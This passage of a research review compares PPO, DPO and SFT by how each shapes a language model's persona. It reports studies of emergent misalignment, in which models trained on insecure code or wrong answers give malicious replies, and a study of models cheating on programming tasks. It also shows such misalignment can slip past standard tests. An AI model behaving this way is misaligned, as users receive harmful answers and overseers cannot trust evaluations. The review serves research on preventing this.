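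The starting model seemed to matter more in RL than in SFT. The researchers repeated the experiments with versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had no safety training. SFT caused about as much misalignment in these versions as in the ordinary ones, but RL caused substantially more. They hypothesize that on-policy training depends more on the model's initial behavior, which makes sense because RL can reinforce only what the model already does sometimes. But the SFT runs used GPT-4o and the RL runs used o3-mini, so the difference may come from the models.

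Even with the same model, data and loss, the choice between updating all of a model's weights and using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, can determine whether a harmful persona appears. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5 32B on the same insecure code with both methods. The model gave misaligned answers 0.3 percent of the time after full SFT and 3.4 percent of the time after LoRA. Full SFT on openly harmful medical advice did produce broad misalignment, at a rate of over 20 percent. A developer who used LoRA for PPO to save memory, but full training for DPO, might therefore wrongly attribute a difference in persona to the choice between PPO and DPO.

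Methods can also differ simply because one of them taught the intended behavior more thoroughly. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, used SFT to teach five models unsafe or sycophantic behavior in one subject and measured how often it appeared in others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another, then approximately

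$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the pair of subjects, but were often similar across models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line.

Suppose $a$ is −0.5 and $b$ is 0.8. A model that gives unsafe answers to 80 percent of medical questions would then do so for about 57 percent of questions about home repairs. For a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 percent of medical questions, the rate on home repairs would be about 31 percent. Both models would lie on the same line, but if the first came from DPO and the second from PPO, PPO would seem to limit the spread of the behavior. Comparing checkpoints with the same rate in the training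 subject avoids this mistake.

The line can change depending on which layers are trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only three late layers of the network, unsafe behavior spread less for the same amount of learning in the training subject, though sycophancy spread as much as before. They didn't train any models with PPO or DPO, so it is unknown whether online sampling changes the line or only a model's position on it.

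### Learning from the model's own bad answers

Research on preventing emergent misalignment offers a more direct test of where the answers come from. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable, such as a request for wrong answers, then remove the instruction when people use the model. They hope the model will link the behavior to the instruction and behave normally without it.

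In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under such an instruction. They then used SFT to train each model on either its own or the other model's answers to the same 6,000 questions. To test the trained models, they asked unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly, and counted malicious answers.

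Training a model on its own unfiltered answers would have had almost no effect. Because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, the average SFT update over a model's own samples is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

The researchers therefore discarded every answer that contained a word starting with "a". This arbitrary rule gave the model something to learn while keeping the data close to what it would write anyway.

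With the training instruction in place, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's. Under an instruction with similar wording but a harmless or opposite meaning, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers caused no misalignment. One plausible reason is that the training instruction already makes GPT-4.1 write such wrong answers itself, so training on them changes little. Qwen's answers also contain unfamiliar wording that GPT-4.1 has to learn.

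In a second experiment with a longer instruction, training a model on its own answers substantially reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. The researchers also trained both models on datasets at five levels of likelihood under the starting model, and misalignment increased as the data became less likely. This likelihood may therefore be a better predictor of misalignment than the source of the data.

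These experiments correspond to the "sampled once" run of the five-run design, except that they use SFT instead of DPO. They suggest that the source of the answers can affect a model's persona, but they don't show how PPO or online DPO would compare with offline DPO.

Evidence from RL is consistent with these results. Dubiński and colleagues discuss a 2025 Anthropic study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation prompting against the misalignment that follows when a model learns to cheat on programming tasks. It worked well when the model wrote its attempts under the inoculation instruction during online RL. An offline version added the instruction to finished attempts and trained on them with SFT, but this did not prevent the misalignment. The two versions differ in algorithm as well as sampling, and in the offline version the model wrote its attempts under a different instruction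 from the one used in training.

Written reasoning may also explain part of the success in RL. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen's wrong answers, with and without the reasoning that led to them. Under the training instruction, misalignment was 3.1 percent with the reasoning and 6.3 percent without it, compared with 18.4 percent in an earlier run on answers Qwen wrote without reasoning. The reasoning often explains that the user wants a wrong answer, which gives the behavior a harmless motive. All these answers came from another model, so the improvement can't be due to on-policy data. A comparison of online and offline training therefore has to include reasoning in both runs or in neither.

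Ordinary tests can miss a harmful persona. When 20 percent of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for each answer in the form of Python code, 22.3 percent were misaligned. Tests of persona should therefore include prompts that resemble the training data. If the PPO and DPO runs used different prompts in training, each model needs tests based on both sets.

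### Staying in character

Persona can also mean a role that a user assigns, such as a character from a novel. Models tend to drift out of such roles in long conversations. Online training has a clear theoretical advantage here, because a model trained offline learns to continue conversations that someone else wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes in them.

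Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of leaving its role at each turn and never returns to it. On average, about 5 percent of its turns in a 10-turn conversation will be out of character, and about 25 percent in a 60-turn conversation. If it always returned to its role at the next turn, the figure would stay at 1 percent for both lengths. Training on the model's own conversations lets it practice returning.

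Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSPD*, tested this with Qwen2.5 7B. In their method, one copy of the model sees a detailed profile of the character and another sees only a short summary. The second copy writes its side of a conversation, and training moves its token probabilities toward those of the first. They compared it with several other methods on two benchmarks, both scored from 1 to 5 by AI judges:

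| Training | CharacterBench, overall | CharacterEval, persona consistency |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.00 | 2.90 |
| SFT, then DPO | 3.15 | 3.08 |
| PPO on whole conversations | 3.39 | 3.47 |
| OSPD with conversations from elsewhere | 3.29 | 3.22 |
| OSPD | 3.51 | 3.49 |

The last two rows best isolate the effect of the conversations' source, because the rest of the method stayed the same. Replacing the model's own conversations with off-policy ones lowered the scores by 0.22 and 0.27, more than removing any other part of the method did.

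The benefit was larger in long conversations. On a separate 100-point measure of consistency with the character's profile, OSPD's score fell from 88.2 after 10 turns to 83.0 after 60, while SFT's fell from 82.0 to 60.0. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues' prediction that online training helps most in extended conversations. PPO also trained on the model's own conversations, but its score still fell from 86.0 to 74.0, so on-policy data alone doesn't prevent drift.

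This is one of the few direct comparisons of PPO and DPO on persona, and PPO scored well above DPO on both benchmarks. However, DPO learned from pairs of consistent and inconsistent answers, while PPO received rewards for several kinds of consistency across a conversation. The results also lack error margins for repeated training runs, though the 0.39 gap between PPO and DPO in persona consistency is much larger than the 0.02 gap between PPO and OSPD.

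Some of PPO's advantage was specific to the characters it had trained on. With new characters from familiar genres, its CharacterBench score fell by 0.15, compared with 0.08 for SFT and OSPD. With characters from new genres, it fell by 0.29, compared with 0.17 for SFT. PPO still scored higher than SFT on these characters, at 3.10 against 2.84.
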